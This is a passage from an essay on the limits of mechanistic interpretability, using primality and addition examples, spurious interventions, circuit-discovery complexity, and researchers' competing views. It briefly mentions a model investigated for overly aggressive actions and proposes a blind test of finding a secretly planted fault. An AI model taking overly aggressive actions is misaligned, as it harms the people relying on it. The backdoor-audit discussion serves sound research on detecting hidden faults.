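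That restriction is not enough either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how a linear map can join two directions that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a layer computes two values for each number. The value $a$ is 1 for multiples of 3 and −1 for other numbers, but no later layer uses it. The value $b$ decides the answer, which is "No" if $b$ is positive and "Yes" if it is negative. An alignment map can use the coordinates $u=a$ and $w=b-2a$. If a researcher copies $u$ from a source number and leaves $w$ alone, the new value of $b$ is

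$$b'=w+2a_{\text{source}}=b+2\,(a_{\text{source}}-a)$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both −1 for 4327, so the model answers "Yes". Copying $u$ from 4317 raises $b$ to 3, and the answer becomes "No". Copying $u$ from another prime changes nothing. The swaps have the same effects as they would if the model used divisibility by 3, even though the model never uses it.

Sutter and colleagues found a realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B. Column addition needs a variable for the carried 1. Copying this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a variable using maps that only rotate the activations. With a slightly more flexible linear map, Sutter and colleagues found a part of the activations that passed the test well. But removing that part lowered accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They acknowledge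 that other components may have compensated. However, they could also link the same carry signal to changes other than 10, which would make no sense in column addition. This is good evidence that the map had created the connection, though Llama may still represent a carry somewhere else.

A researcher who finds a direction for "divisible by 3" should also remove it and measure how much worse the model performs. They should check whether unrelated links, such as one from "divisible by 3" to the answer "Tuesday", pass the same test just as easily. The variable's location also matters. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement between two models under every corresponding intervention does not necessarily show where in the network each variable is represented.

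Such tests can rule out some explanations, but more than one may pass. For example, the claim that a model memorised 4317 and the claim that it detected a factor of 3 lead to different predictions about its answers for numbers it has never seen.

### When the true explanation is too long

Even if only one explanation remains, it may be a list of several hundred small influences, like Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics for addition. Whether a short summary of such a list is useful depends on how much of the effect comes from a few of them.

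Imagine that the lead of "Yes" over "No" is the sum of $m$ independent cues of about the same strength, each of which varies from number to number along a bell curve. An explanation that lists only $k$ of them predicts the model's answer correctly with probability

$$P=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{\frac km}$$

If 400 cues decided the answer, a list of 20 would predict the model's answer correctly 57% of the time, only slightly better than chance. A list of 200 would be correct 75% of the time, and reaching 90% would take 362. A short explanation would therefore have to leave out most of the cues that decided the answer.

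The result is different if a few cues dominate. If the second cue is half as strong as the first, the third a third as strong, and so on, the top five predict the answer 89% of the time. Real models vary in how much a few components dominate. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments on true and false statements, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. Nobody seems to have measured this for primality, although a researcher could rank the components by their effect on the answer and see how fast the effects fall off.

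Many small influences can also have a simple summary. If a model has memorised the 2,262 primes below 20,000, saying so is a short and true explanation of how it produced its "Yes" for 17077. Predicting all its other answers would still require the list, but there would be no deeper rule to discover. A long list is a problem only if its items don't fall into groups that people can describe.

Finding a short explanation can be hard even if one exists. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that, in networks made only of MLP layers, it is NP-hard to find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for one input. This means that no known method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Trying every set of 10 neurons out of 1,000 would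 take about $2.6\times10^{23}$ attempts. The problem is still hard for shallower networks, and for many problems of this type, even finding an approximate solution is hard.

These are worst-case results, so a real network could be easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues also identify some less ambitious problems that a computer can solve quickly. One is to find a working circuit with at least one neuron that it cannot do without. If the whole network works and an empty one does not, removing neurons one at a time must eventually change the answer. The circuit just before that change works and needs the neuron that was removed next, although many of its other neurons may be superfluous.

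Practical methods involve a similar compromise. The running time of the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows roughly with the square of the number of places it compares in the model, so the method takes about four times as long when that number doubles. That is manageable, but the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. Someone who reports a large circuit for primality may therefore have missed a much simpler one.

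A circuit for one number is also easier to find than a circuit for all numbers. A small circuit that reproduces the answer for 4317 could fail for 4323, and someone who tested only 4317 would not notice. Adolfi and colleagues would call such a circuit locally but not globally faithful.

### How far interpretability can go

Researchers draw very different conclusions from this, partly because they want explanations for different purposes. Amodei's 2025 essay is among the most hopeful. He compares the goal to an MRI scan that could reveal a model's faults, and writes that Anthropic aims to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. Such a scan would need to find the faults that matter, including ones nobody had thought to look for, but it would not need to explain every answer.

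The best evidence for Amodei's view would come from blind tests. For instance, one group could secretly train a model to call every multiple of 113 prime, and other groups could try to find the fault, some with access to the model's activations and some with only its answers. If the groups with access to the activations consistently found more hidden faults, the hope of a general scan would be hard to dismiss. If they did no better by 2027, Amodei should lower his expectations. Anthropic's investigation of Claude Mythos Preview was not such a test, because researchers knew about the model's overly aggressive actions before they examined its internals.

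Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that the search for mechanisms is misguided. They regard large models as complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour can't be explained by a short description of their parts. They doubt that anyone could compress a model, which can take up a terabyte, into an explanation a person can grasp. They would rather start with large-scale patterns in the activations and move to finer detail only where it helps.

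The calculation with 400 equal cues supports their argument, while the one with a few dominant cues does not. The argument is strongest against completely explaining a whole model and weaker against explaining one narrow behaviour, for which most of the terabyte may be irrelevant. They should change their minds if researchers could repeatedly explain behaviours of large models in a page or two, and those explanations correctly predicted mistakes that nobody had seen. Explaining how a model immediately answers whether a number is prime would be a small example. Successes on hand-picked cases would not be enough, because attribution graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

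Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a position between these in late 2025. They had become less optimistic about reverse-engineering models completely, and proposed starting with the simplest method that might work and judging partial understanding by whether it helps with concrete problems. Nanda's view deserves some weight because his 2023 explanation of how a one-layer network does modular addition is one of the most complete so far.

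On this approach, it doesn't matter much if several explanations fit, as long as the one in use gives good results. But a method can be useful for one purpose and misleading for another. Researchers could use the carry direction in Llama to control the answer, changing it from 91 to 81, but it would be a poor guide to why the model gets a sum wrong. Nanda and colleagues can reply that a good test task would expose this problem. They would have reason to return to the more ambitious goal if detailed reverse-engineering found serious faults that simpler methods kept missing. Their approach would have less to offer if questioning the model and testing its answers always worked as well as examining its activations.

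Others object that the common claim that nobody knows how these models work is overstated. Developers know every operation in a forward pass, and researchers have explained several small networks in detail and traced parts of the arithmetic in larger ones. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that this is still far from understanding the model, and that would be true of most answers. The two sides could settle much of this by specifying what they mean by knowing. For example, a critic could choose 100 composite numbers without small factors, and someone who claims to understand a particular model could predict which of them it will call prime before running it with thinking switched off.
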